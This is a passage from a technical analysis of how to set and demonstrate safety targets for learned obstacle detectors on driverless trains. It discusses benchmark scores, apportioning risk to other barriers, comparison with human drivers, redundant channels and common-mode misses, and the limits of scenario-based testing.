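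Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, avoided the overlap by taking their training and test images from different places. They also picked the frames by hand for variety, noting that an older collection of 105,352 images is effectively much smaller because so many frames are alike. On 500 test images, their best network reached an AP of 71.2 for people, 45.5 for road vehicles and 15.3 for bicycles. Before training on railway images, the same network scored 54.5 for people. The benchmark grades objects by their size in the image and by how much of them is hidden, which shows what makes detection hard but not how far away the detector works.

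*SynRailObs* (2025) reports results by distance for four networks trained on synthetic images. Their AP, averaged over obstacle types, was 69 to 74 at up to 15 m and 42 to 48 at 60 to 75 m. At the experimental site, an obstacle 70 m away was less than 20 pixels in size. The paper describes the networks as reliable up to 45 m. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 29 km/h or less. A longer lens or a sharper camera would extend the range, so these distances are not a limit on learned detectors in general.

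AP has no simple confidence interval because it is not a share of obstacles. The last column below shows the interval each score would have if it were a success rate over independent cases. It would be better to count different people or vehicles as the cases, but the closest available counts are of sequences and images. Only the prototype with infrared and ultrasonic sensors is scored by intrusions.

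| Source | Unit counted | Distance | Cases treated as independent | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominguez Sanchez and colleagues | Marked box | Up to 250 m | 21 sequences | AP 76.7 for people | 53% to 92% |
| Bätz and colleagues | Marked box | Graded by image size | 500 images | AP 71.2 for people | 67% to 75% |
| *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision*, strict rule | Intrusion | Ultrasonic range | 40 intrusions | 34 detected | 70% to 94% |
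| The same prototype, weighing by probability | Intrusion | Ultrasonic range | 40 intrusions | 38 detected | 83% to 99% |

The first interval is probably still too narrow, because the test frames made up only 15% of the dataset and may not have included all 21 sequences. The scores also don't establish the rate of misses per encounter. A network with an AP of 71.2 on single images might detect nearly every person at some point during an approach, or never detect a quarter of them.

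By the 3/p rule, showing that a detector meets even safe.trAIn's 1% target takes about 300 encounters without a miss. These encounters would have to involve different obstacles. At 120 km/h, the detector would have to report each obstacle from at least 794 m away, more than three times the longest distance in the table.

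## Setting a less demanding target for the detector

A railway that cannot show by testing that its detector meets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour may be able to justify a weaker target. European rules allow this if other safety barriers provide the rest of the protection. Engineers estimate how much those barriers reduce the risk, then set the detector's target to cover what remains. The rules also allow a comparison with a system already in use, which for obstacle detection means the driver.

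### Credit for other barriers

Fences keep people and animals off the line, and gates keep road traffic off level crossings. Train protection keeps a train out of an occupied section. A crashworthy front absorbs some of the energy of a collision, protecting the passengers. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025), from the European Union's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, shows how engineers quantify such barriers. ATO stands for automatic train operation, here without a driver.

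The analysts start with the harm a failure could do if nothing else prevented it, and take the European design target for that harm, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ per hour, as the function's initial TFFR. For failures that could at most injure people, they add limits of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. They then look for barriers outside the function, estimate how much each reduces the risk, and raise the TFFR accordingly.

The credit for a technical barrier depends on its failure rate and on how often staff inspect it. Suppose a device fails once in 100,000 hours and staff inspect it every 1,000 hours. A failure then lasts 500 hours on average before anyone finds it, so the device is out of order 0.5% of the time. If it always prevents the accident when it works, its credit is 200, and an initial TFFR of 10⁻⁹ rises to 2 × 10⁻⁷. For a human barrier, the analysts score the task, the working conditions and the level of stress.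 They also give credit for physical conditions that an accident requires. For example, a train with its brakes released rolls away only on a slope, so if three in ten stopping places are on a slope, the credit is about 3.3.

After apportionment, the function that computes the train's operating speed has a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour, with train protection as one of its barriers. The target for the function that opens the doors remains 10⁻⁹ per hour. The designers had assumed that the module that drives the train would need only Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1, but the analysts could not confirm this. Apportionment can therefore leave a function with a stricter target than its designers assumed.

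Europe's Rail leaves perception to a companion work package and gives no final TFFR for a detector. It also warns that detecting an obstacle and reacting to it are hard to separate. It derives a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the function that chooses a reaction to an incident. If the limit for the whole chain from sensor to brake were also 10⁻⁷ per hour, that function would leave no allowance for detector failures.

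The same steps can still be applied to a detector. The credits below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. Fences, rock nets and crossing gates are assumed to keep out nine in ten obstacles, and a crashworthy front is assumed to prevent multiple deaths in nine in ten collisions with heavy objects.

| Step | Passengers, heavy obstacle | Person on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Initial TFFR per hour | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
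| Credit for fences, nets and gates | 10 | 10 |
| Credit for train protection | none | none |
| Credit for a crashworthy front | 10 | none |
| Left for the detector | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

Train protection would earn credit only for obstacles that are themselves trains. A crashworthy front does nothing for a person on the track.

Analysts can easily count a fence twice when they convert these rates into miss probabilities. Suppose trains would meet a person once in 1,000 hours on an unfenced line, and the fence reduces this to the example rate of once in 10,000 hours. For a limit of 10⁻⁷, the fence raises the allowed miss probability from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. An analyst can get 10⁻³ by using either the fenced encounter rate with the initial TFFR or the unfenced rate with the TFFR of 10⁻⁶ from the table. An encounter rate measured on fenced track already includes the fence's effect, so combining it with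 the TFFR of 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻², which is ten times too lenient.

A freight train can have a less demanding target even without credit for barriers. Gleirscher and colleagues use 10⁻⁷ per hour for freight trains, and the European severity classes help justify this. A driverless freight train has no one on board to be killed in a collision, so the main potential victim is a person on the track. However, a derailed wagon can block the neighbouring track in front of a passenger train, and some wagons carry dangerous goods. The argument is strongest on lines without passenger traffic.

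### The independence of the barriers

Multiplying the credits is correct only if the barriers fail independently of the detector and of each other. Europe's Rail assumes that its barriers are fully independent of the functions it analyses. That is plausible for a door function and a separate circuit that cuts traction while a door is open, but less so for a detector and a fence, because the same weather can affect both.

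Suppose that a fence lets through 10% of attempted intrusions and that the detector would miss 1% of them. If the two were independent, one intrusion in 1,000 would get past both. Now suppose that 5% of the attempts happen in storms that flatten the fence and raise the detector's miss probability to 10%. If the averages stay the same, about 5.3 intrusions in 1,000 get past both, nearly all of them in storms. Half of the obstacles that reach the track would arrive in storms, so a test in average weather would greatly underestimate how often the detector misses them.

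Deliberate acts cause a similar problem. Someone who cuts a fence to put a concrete slab on the rails defeats a barrier and creates an obstacle at the same time. Europe's Rail excludes sabotage from its hazard identification, but the accident records that Lahneche and colleagues used include a category for obstacles deliberately placed on the track.

The horn illustrates another kind of dependence. Europe's Rail lists prompt braking after the perception system detects an obstacle as one of the barriers for a horn that fails to sound. This is reasonable when the horn is broken, but an analysis of the detector cannot count the horn as a barrier, because a train does not warn a person it has not detected. The same entry mentions fences and level-crossing equipment, but the analysts gave them no credit because they did not know the conditions, which differ from line to line.

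Many existing barriers also depend on a driver. Under current European rules, a passenger alarm sounds in the cab, and the train brakes if the driver does not acknowledge it within ten seconds. Europe's Rail points out that without a driver to acknowledge the alarm, a burning train could stop in a tunnel. Some other barriers on its list are only proposals. A railway that counts a barrier when setting the detector's target has to build and maintain that barrier, and recalculate the target if the barrier is lost.

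Testers need only 29 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a fence stops at least 90% of attempts, although these would have to resemble what trespassers and falling trees actually do. Checking that the fence and detector fail independently is much harder. To confirm directly that together they let through no more than one intrusion in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 attempts at both, including a realistic share of storms. Apportionment reduces testing by replacing this joint test with separate ones, so it relies on the evidence for independence. Engineers can strengthen that evidence by looking for shared causes of failure, but they cannot be sure of having found them all.

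### Comparison with the driver

Zeller gives the safe.trAIn project's overall aim as a detector "as good as driver" and cites the rule that allows comparison with a reference system. Because regional trains rarely meet obstacles, the project set its target as a 1% probability of failure on demand instead of an hourly rate. It equates this probability with one minus recall. The target therefore limits the share of missed obstacles only if testers count recall per obstacle.

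Europe's Rail tried the same rule and found no suitable reference system for any of its hazards. A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar conditions. Europe's Rail rejected driverless metros because their surroundings are so different. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a human driver qualifies, and they report a consensus that colour cameras are similar enough to the human eye. If a detector's inputs differ from the driver's, the supplier has to show an equal level of safety in another way. The safe.trAIn design uses lidar as well as cameras, so a simple comparison with the driver probably does not cover the whole design.

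The comparison also requires a figure for how often drivers miss obstacles, and good data are scarce. Zeller bases the 1% on "further analysis" and on ATO-Risk, but he does not show the calculation. The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research funded ATO-Risk to derive risk criteria for automated trains. According to Tagiew and Balaji, the project's report contains a table of human error probabilities for different cases of obstacle detection. These come from human reliability analysis, a theoretical method. Tagiew and Balaji rank it as the least realistic way of measuring driver performance. They consider safety records the most realistic source, but operators rarely publish them.

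Simulators could help if researchers counted the misses, which the published data from the cube experiments leave out. If drivers had overlooked 7 of 711 cubes, the 95% interval for their miss probability would run from 0.4% to 2%, even if all the trials were independent. The drivers also knew they would not hit the cubes and did not have to brake, so their miss rate in service could differ. The 1% target may be about right, but no published measurements confirm it.

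The target makes testing practical. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%, 299 independent encounters without a miss support the claim of a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. At 15 minutes per staged encounter, the test would take about 75 hours on one track, and a supplier could repeat it after each retraining. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to 473 encounters, or about 118 hours. To have a good chance of passing, a detector must still have a miss rate well below 1%.

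At the example encounter rate, a miss probability of 1% means 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, which is ten times the European target for a critical accident and 1,000 times the target for a catastrophic one. The example fleet would miss five obstacles a year. If trains met an obstacle every 770 hours, as the regional accident records suggest, the fleet would miss about 65 a year. The comparison with the driver makes these misses acceptable only on the ground that drivers would have missed about as many.

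TÜV Rheinland derived safety requirements for the safe.trAIn project and assessed its safety case as an exercise. In its final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, Röhrig and Walter (2025) state that the system's detection performance in tests was insufficient for its intended use. They add that the safety case relies heavily on tests, and that tests of such complex systems are representative only to a limited degree.

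### What the accident figures measure

Lahneche and colleagues estimate that drivers avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% overall. These figures measure something different from a detector's miss rate, because Lahneche and colleagues count a success only when the driver detects the obstacle and reacts soon enough to stop short of it. A driver who sees the obstacle, sounds the horn, brakes and still hits it counts as a failure. So although drivers fail to avoid 72% of collisions even on a straight track in daylight, this does not show that a detector that misses 1% of obstacles is 72 times better, or that 1% is too strict a target.

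The share of collisions avoided depends on speed, braking and sight lines as well as on detection. If a driver travelling at 100 km/h notices every person on the track at 240 m and brakes at once at 1 m/s², the train still reaches them at about 61 km/h. The driver detects everyone but avoids a collision only if the person steps aside. A detector with the same range would do no better. A driver could notice 99% of obstacles and still avoid only 28% of collisions.

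What "as good as a driver" requires depends heavily on the measure chosen. Suppose that a detector sees as far at night as drivers do by day, but avoids no collisions on curves. Straight track by day and night makes up 61% of train running, according to Lahneche and colleagues. If the detector never missed an obstacle, it would avoid 28% of collisions there, or 17% overall, compared with 12% for drivers. Judged by collisions avoided, it could therefore miss about 32% of obstacles, instead of 1%, and still match drivers. This calculation ignores the benefits of sounding the horn and of hitting an obstacle at a lower speed, which are lost whenever the detector misses one.

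The accident figures are more uncertain than their confidence interval suggests, because the interval reflects only the limited number of accidents. Lahneche and colleagues could use only 611 of their 921 records, because the others had a missing or inconsistent location. The study also assumes that drivers avoid no collisions at night and on curves. If they avoided 10% of these, the same records would imply that they avoid 36% in good visibility and 21% overall.

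The assumption that obstacles are equally common everywhere matters even more. If obstacles were 40% more common at night and on curves than on straight track by day, the records would look the same even if drivers never avoided a collision. This could well be true, because wild animals are one of the three most frequent categories in the data and many of them move at night. The study accepts that its assumptions need testing and suggests surveying drivers about what they can see at night and on curves. Until somebody does this, the figures show that a driver is far from a perfect safeguard, but they only weakly support any particular target.

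### Public tolerance and people on the track

The public may refuse to accept an automated train even if it meets a target based on driver performance. People may forgive a driver who overlooked someone in the dark more readily than a company whose machine did the same. Lahneche and colleagues reply that drivers cannot avoid every collision, so expectations of automated trains should be reasonable. That is fair as far as the number of collisions goes, and a railway that demanded perfection would keep its drivers even when a machine was safer.

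However, a detector with the same average miss rate as drivers can have a different pattern of misses. A driver who overlooks a person in dark clothes may notice the next one, and another driver might have seen both, but a network with fixed weights can miss the same kind of person on every train in the fleet. A detector could match drivers overall by doing better at night and worse with small children, which few people would consider equally good. After the first such accident, the railway would know that all its trains shared the weakness and might have to stop them. The railway can reduce this problem by setting limits for separate groups, but each 1% limit must then be tested with its own 299 encounters.

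A further objection to the emphasis on passengers is that people on the track can place the stricter demand on the detector. Passengers have the stricter hourly target, but trains meet people on the track more often than heavy obstacles. At the example encounter rate, a detector with a miss probability of 1% just meets the catastrophic target if one encounter in 1,000 involves a heavy obstacle, but it would miss people about 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is ten times the critical target. According to Zeller, current German operating rules aim to protect passengers, but public acceptance will probably require protecting people on the track too.

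To close that gap, the railway would need a credit of 10 from something that protects a person after the detector has missed them. The obvious candidate is people stepping aside on their own, which nine out of ten would have to do without hearing the horn. When Europe's Rail considers passengers who notice a fire as a human barrier, it requires an intuitive task, clear rules and good training. A trespasser has had no training, and a small child or a person who intends to die will not step aside. Railways could argue that trespassers accept part of the risk, but that argument does not apply to track workers or people stuck on a level crossing.

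Without such a credit, the railway needs a miss probability of 10⁻³ for people, which takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss to demonstrate. It would also have to demonstrate the 1% miss probability for heavy obstacles separately, because encounters with dummies provide little evidence of how the detector handles a landslide. Staging 299 different rockfalls, fallen trees and stranded trucks is possible, but it would take much longer than 75 hours.

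## Dividing the hazard rate among redundant channels

Designers can keep the target unchanged by combining several detectors, called channels, and making the train brake if any one of them reports an obstacle. The combined detector then misses an obstacle only if every channel misses it. If the channels miss obstacles independently, the probability of a joint miss is the product of their miss probabilities. Each channel then needs only a moderately low miss probability, which testers can demonstrate on a test track.

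### The saving from multiplication

At the example encounter rate, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows a miss probability of 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating this for a single channel takes about 300,000 staged encounters. With two independent channels, each may miss one obstacle in 316, which takes about 950 encounters to demonstrate. With three, each may miss about 2.2%, which takes about 140. Since one train can carry all three channels, the test would take about 35 hours on one track, compared with 15 years for a single channel.

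Adding channels also increases false alarms, because any channel can stop the train. If six channels each cause one needless stop in 1,000 hours, and do so at different times, the example fleet makes 30,000 needless stops a year, compared with 5,000 with one channel.

### The Bremen calculation

Gleirscher and colleagues apply this arithmetic to a freight train with cameras as its only sensors. Their basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. They use a neural network in one channel and conventional image processing in the other, but would also accept two differently trained networks. A voter compares the outputs and reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does.

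They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. From published failure rates, they conclude that neither kind of channel currently gets below 2%. The full detector has three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. With two demands every 24 hours, the calculation is:

- Both channels of one module miss: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016
- All three modules miss: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹
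- Hazard rate: 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The result is about 290 times lower than the target of 10⁻⁷, even though each of the detector's six channels misses one obstacle in 25.

In a later report that revises the paper, Peleska and colleagues correct the rate for a single module to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour but leave the figure for three modules unchanged. They also consider a cheaper arrangement of two modules, which would give 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about twice the target. They suggest that better channels would eventually allow a two-out-of-three voting rule, so that a single module could no longer stop the train needlessly. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, that rule gives about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet the target, each channel could miss at most about 2.5%.

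### Misses common to all three modules

All these figures assume that the three modules miss obstacles independently. The table shows the effect on the Bremen design if a small share of each module's misses involves obstacles that the other two also miss. Engineers who analyse redundant hardware call this share the beta factor.

| Share of a module's misses common to all three | Joint misses per encounter | Per hour at 2 encounters a day | Per hour at 1 encounter in 10,000 hours |
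|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.1% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

With two encounters a day, the design fails its target if one in 1,000 of a module's misses is common to all three. If 1% are common, the hazard rate is 13 times the target and about 3,900 times the calculated figure. Independent misses then add little to the hazard rate, so improving each channel helps only if it also reduces the common misses.

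To meet the target at this encounter rate, the modules may jointly miss at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of obstacles. Showing this by testing takes the same 2.5 million encounters as for a single detector, because a joint miss is a miss by the whole system. Redundancy therefore shortens the test only to the extent that something other than testing supports the assumption that the modules fail independently.

Redundancy can still improve a detector's chance of passing a test of a given length by making it miss fewer obstacles. At the example encounter rate, passing a test of 3,000 staged encounters supports a claim of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A single channel that misses 4% of obstacles has no realistic chance of passing, while a combination with a joint miss probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 74% chance. Because the test covers the whole combination, the claim would not need to assume that the channels fail independently.

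### Why separately built channels fail together

Channels built by separate teams with separate equipment do not necessarily fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a voter compares the outputs.

They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, a number θ(x) gives the share of those programmers whose program would fail on it. It measures, in effect, how difficult the input is. Two programs drawn separately from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all the inputs that occur in service, the probability that both fail is the mean of θ², which equals

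(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product that the independence assumption gives. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though the programmers never communicated.

The model applies to obstacle detectors if the population consists of all the channels that competent teams might build. Suppose that nine in ten obstacles are easy, with a miss probability of 1% for each channel, and that the rest are hard, with a miss probability of 31%. The average is still 4%. Two channels both miss an obstacle with probability 0.0097, about six times the 0.0016 expected if they were independent. The probability that six channels all miss it is 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. The Bremen design would then have a hazard rate of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 74 times its target, although the misses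 of any two channels have a correlation of only 0.21.

Adding channels also helps only up to a limit. If one obstacle in 100,000 would be missed by every camera channel that anyone could build, the joint miss probability stays at 10⁻⁵ or above, however many camera channels are used. With two obstacle encounters a day, these shared misses alone contribute 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour to the hazard rate.

Eckhardt and Lee count coincident errors both from related faults that give the same wrong output and from unrelated faults that the same input happens to trigger. In ordinary software, unrelated faults often give different wrong outputs, so the voter can detect an error. Channels that report only "obstacle" or "clear" lack this protection because every miss produces the same output. If one network misses a person because of dark clothes and another misses the same person because of an unusual posture,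 the voter receives "clear" from both.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that examines radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

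Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on some inputs, as many as eight programs failed together. If the programs failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson report, the chance of this happening even once in the million tests would be less than one in ten billion. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems, quotes their conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

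Knight and Leveson suspected beforehand that people who solve the same hard problem make the same mistakes, for example in handling boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also cite a finding that about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe had shared faults. Swedish State Railways used redundant software around Gothenburg, where two separately written programs controlled points and signals, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

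Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the experiment as concerning one hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures, which is a fair limit on the result. The experiment shows that separate development does not guarantee independence, and the Bremen calculation needs independence to hold almost perfectly. It does not show that redundancy is useless, and student programs for a missile problem cannot supply a beta factor for train cameras.

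N-version programming has become topical again because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with producing many versions from one specification. Extra neural networks are also fairly cheap once the training images exist. But railway images are scarce, and two networks trained on the same collection have the same gaps. Six networks trained without a single picture of a fallen tarpaulin may all miss one. Separate image collections would help, although two teams filming in the same country would probably both record many ordinary people in daylight and few landslides.

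### Channels with different sensors

A more promising idea is to use channels for which different obstacles are difficult. With two different kinds of channel, the extra term in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes the covariance of their difficulties, which can be negative. Suppose again that each channel misses 31% of a hard tenth of obstacles and 1% of the rest. If a camera and a lidar have the same hard tenth, they jointly miss 0.97% of obstacles. If their hard tenths do not overlap, they jointly miss 0.07%, less than half the 0.16% expected if they failed independently.

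Adding a lidar to a camera can be expected to bring some benefit, because a lidar supplies its own light and so is far less affected by darkness. Conditions such as heavy snow, dense fog and bushes that hide the track on a curve affect both sensors. Distance also makes detection harder for both, since a distant obstacle covers few pixels and returns few laser points. Peleska and colleagues favour adding radar, lidar or infrared sensors, but say the benefit depends on a risk evaluation for each technology like the one they carried out for cameras.

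Testers can measure how much the misses of two channels overlap. In 3,000 staged encounters, the camera and lidar in the example would both miss about 29 obstacles if the same obstacles were hard for both to detect, about five if their misses were independent, and about two if no obstacle was hard for both. The first case, which is the worst, would be easy to recognize. But the result would apply only to the staged mix of obstacles and weather, so testers could not use a test without snow to measure how often both sensors fail in snow.

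### A statistical test on explanation maps

Gleirscher and colleagues argue that the channels' hardware is independent because the cameras, boards, power supplies and wiring are separate. They accept that fog, snow and sandstorms can disturb both cameras, but expect at least one channel to detect the disturbance because its successive images would show no recognisable shapes or would look like random noise. The train would then make an emergency stop. This seems reasonable for dense fog. In light haze, however, a camera may still produce a sharp picture of the nearby track while a person 700 m away disappears into the background, and the check could easily accept such images.

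A proposed statistical test checks whether the image-processing software in the two channels is independent. Both channels process the same images in the same order. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's output and marks them on a grid, producing one explanation map per channel. The testers then use a chi-squared test to compare the observed frequency of coinciding marks with the frequency expected by chance. If the difference is too large, they conclude that the channels depend on each other, and the developers retrain the network on other data or change its structure.

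The test can show that two channels rely on the same parts of an image, but two good detectors should do so, because both ought to rely on the pixels that show the obstacle. Suppose that an obstacle covers a certain pixel in 1% of the images, and that each channel marks the pixel as essential in 90% of those images and in no others. If the channels' marks are independent within those images, both channels mark the pixel in 0.81% of all images. That is 100 times the 0.0081% expected if the marks were independent across all images. The test would reject this pair even if the two channels never missed the same obstacle.

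The converse inference is also doubtful. Gleirscher and colleagues infer independent misses from independent maps, but two channels can reach the same wrong output from different pixels. One may report "clear" because the ballast looks smooth and the other because the rails look unbroken, while both miss the person between the rails. The misses would then coincide even though the maps looked unrelated. Applying the chi-squared test to the misses themselves would be more direct.

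Even then, a test that finds no dependence does not establish independence, because the sample may contain too few joint misses to reveal dependence. Suppose that one obstacle in 1,000 is invisible to all six channels, which otherwise miss obstacles independently, and that each channel's total miss probability is still 4%. In 3,000 encounters, two channels would have 7.6 joint misses on average instead of 4.8. A test at the usual 5% significance level would detect the difference only about one time in four. Yet the invisible obstacles would raise the hazard rate to about 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the target. Developers who retrain and test again after each rejection also give a dependent pair more chances to pass.

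A chi-squared test of independence becomes impractical for whole modules because, as a rule of thumb, it needs at least five expected cases in each category. Reaching five expected joint misses takes about 3,100 encounters for two channels, about two million for two modules, and about 1.2 billion for three modules. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude more generally that experiments cannot justify independence at very low failure rates. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak for engineers to adopt it as an axiom.

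### Redundancy in EN 50129

Gleirscher and colleagues point out that the railway standard EN 50129 similarly accepts redundancy as a way to achieve fail-safety only against random hardware faults, not against faults in the software or in a network's training. They therefore turn to UL 4600, which allows a safety case to include the remaining errors of a trained network.

The restriction makes sense, because comparing two boards protects a train only if one of them fails before the other. Gleirscher and colleagues themselves use a rule from EN 50129 that relies on the same condition. They conclude that their design need not detect a failure of all three modules, because the modules must agree and the voter therefore detects a failure of one or two immediately.

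That rule works for faults that occur one after another. A blind spot common to all three modules is present from the first day of service, and the voter sees no earlier disagreement that would reveal it. The modules agree when the track is clear and when they all recognise an obstacle. If none of them recognises an obstacle, they all report a clear track and the train keeps going.

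## Covering scenarios instead of measuring a failure rate

Testing reveals a blind spot shared by all channels only if a test includes an obstacle that triggers it. In scenario-based testing, developers look for such obstacles systematically. They describe the operational design domain (ODD), split it into scenarios, and test the detector in each one. They then argue that the scenarios leave out nothing important, instead of measuring a failure rate.

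### Building a scenario catalogue

Road-vehicle developers worked out the method in a family of German projects called PEGASUS. In 2026, another German research project was adapting it to main-line trains. Its starting point is that engineers cannot justify a learned detector by analysing its parts one at a time, so they have to observe its behaviour in many situations. Most tests would run in a simulator, and the rest on test tracks and real lines.

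The project describes an ODD on six levels: the railway infrastructure, its surroundings, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information such as maps. Engineers break each level down into parameters and divide the range of each parameter into bands. They then develop the scenarios in three steps:

- A functional scenario describes a situation in words, for example a train approaching an obstacle. It has variants for obstacles that cross the track and obstacles that stay on it.
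- A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, such as the size of the obstacle, its distance and the weather. Some ranges lead to a near miss and others to an unavoidable collision.
- A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example a fallen tree 40 cm thick, 700 m ahead, in light rain at dusk.

A software tool will choose the values and calculate how much of the ODD they cover. The bands must be narrow enough to separate conditions that matter for safety, but every additional band multiplies the number of possible tests.

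To check that the ODD description is complete, the project sets requirements for each level and names sources to compare the description with, including digital line registers and operating rules for infrastructure. This check should work well for tunnels and level crossings, because the railway already has a list of them, but there is no register of everything that people, animals and storms might put on the track.

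The safe.trAIn project also relied on a kind of completeness argument. Zeller and Schnitzer list safety concerns specific to AI, beginning with an inadequate ODD, and aim to show that the developers have dealt with each one. For the ODD, they offer varied evidence from how the team defined and maintained it. They derived their list from published ones, which they point out are not presented as complete. They also mention a pedestrian detector for road vehicles whose safety argument was huge despite a very restricted ODD, and still not clearly complete. A careful process makes omissions less likely but does not measure how many remain.

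### Combinations of conditions

Even a modest catalogue of scenarios has too many combinations to test on real track. Suppose engineers describe an encounter by eight factors: the obstacle's type, size and distance, the light, weather, track layout, background and train speed. If each factor has four levels, there are 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. At 15 minutes each, staging every combination once would take about 3.3 years on one track. Testing each one 299 times, enough to support a claim that its failure rate is below 1%, would take 980 years.

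Testers of conventional software often settle for covering all pairs, which means choosing tests so that every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. With eight factors of four levels each, there are 28 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, so the tests have to include 448 combinations. A single test includes 28 of them, and a standard design covers every combination twice in only 32 tests, which a crew could stage in a day.

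This saving is justified only if failures depend on no more than two conditions at once. That is often true of programming mistakes, but there is little reason to expect it of a neural network. A detector might recognise people at dusk, people in dark clothes and people in front of hedges, yet miss a person in dark clothes in front of a hedge at dusk. There are 3,584 ways to combine levels from three of the eight factors, and 32 tests can cover at most half of them.

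The choice of factors matters more than the number of combinations. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured pair coverage for a public collection of images taken from trains and trams. The images covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, such as fences, people and track beds, or 99.7%. The weather in the test images was sunny, rainy or cloudy, but never foggy. Sahu and Carlan then added artificial fog and tested a network that marks the track area, scoring it on how well the areas it marked overlapped the true ones. Its score fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Real fog might have a larger or smaller effect, but the coverage figure could not reveal the problem because fog was not on the list of factors.

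Sahu and Carlan also note that a single image is enough to count a combination as covered. Full coverage therefore means that the testers have tried every combination on their list at least once, which is very weak evidence about how often the detector fails in any one scenario.

### From scenario results to a miss probability

A railway can combine scenario results into an overall miss probability if it knows how common each scenario is. Let wᵢ be the exposure weight of scenario i, which is its share of all encounters, and let pᵢ be the detector's miss probability in that scenario. The overall miss probability is then

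p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Statisticians call this a stratified estimate. Suppose that a catalogue has 1,000 scenarios and the detector passes all 299 tests in each. That takes 299,000 tests, or 15 years on one track, yet the upper limit on the miss rate in each scenario is still 1%. Putting 1% into the formula for every pᵢ gives an overall limit of 1%, whatever the weights. The separate limits are also less secure than they look, because a detector that misses slightly more than 1% of the time in a scenario has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. To be 95% confident in all 1,000 limits at once, the testers would need the detector to pass about 985 tests per scenario without a miss.

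Pooling the tests gives a much better overall limit, because a detector that missed 1% of obstacles in every scenario would have produced about 3,000 misses. If scenario i receives nᵢ tests, the chance of seeing no miss at all is at most e raised to the power −(n₁p₁ + … + nₖpₖ). At 95% confidence, the sum in the brackets can therefore be no more than about 3. The worst case consistent with this puts all the misses in the scenario that is most common relative to its number of tests, which gives

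p ≤ 3 × (largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ)

The table applies this limit to 299,000 clean tests.

| How the testers divide the tests | Most common scenario | Upper limit on the overall miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| 299 per scenario | 0.1% of encounters (all equally common) | 10⁻⁵ |
| 299 per scenario | 5% of encounters | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 299 per scenario | 20% of encounters | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| In proportion to exposure | Any share | 10⁻⁵ |

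The best possible result is 10⁻⁵, the same as for 299,000 encounters drawn at random without any catalogue. Splitting the ODD into scenarios can therefore only ensure the right mix of tests, and doesn't reduce the number of tests without a miss that a given miss probability requires.

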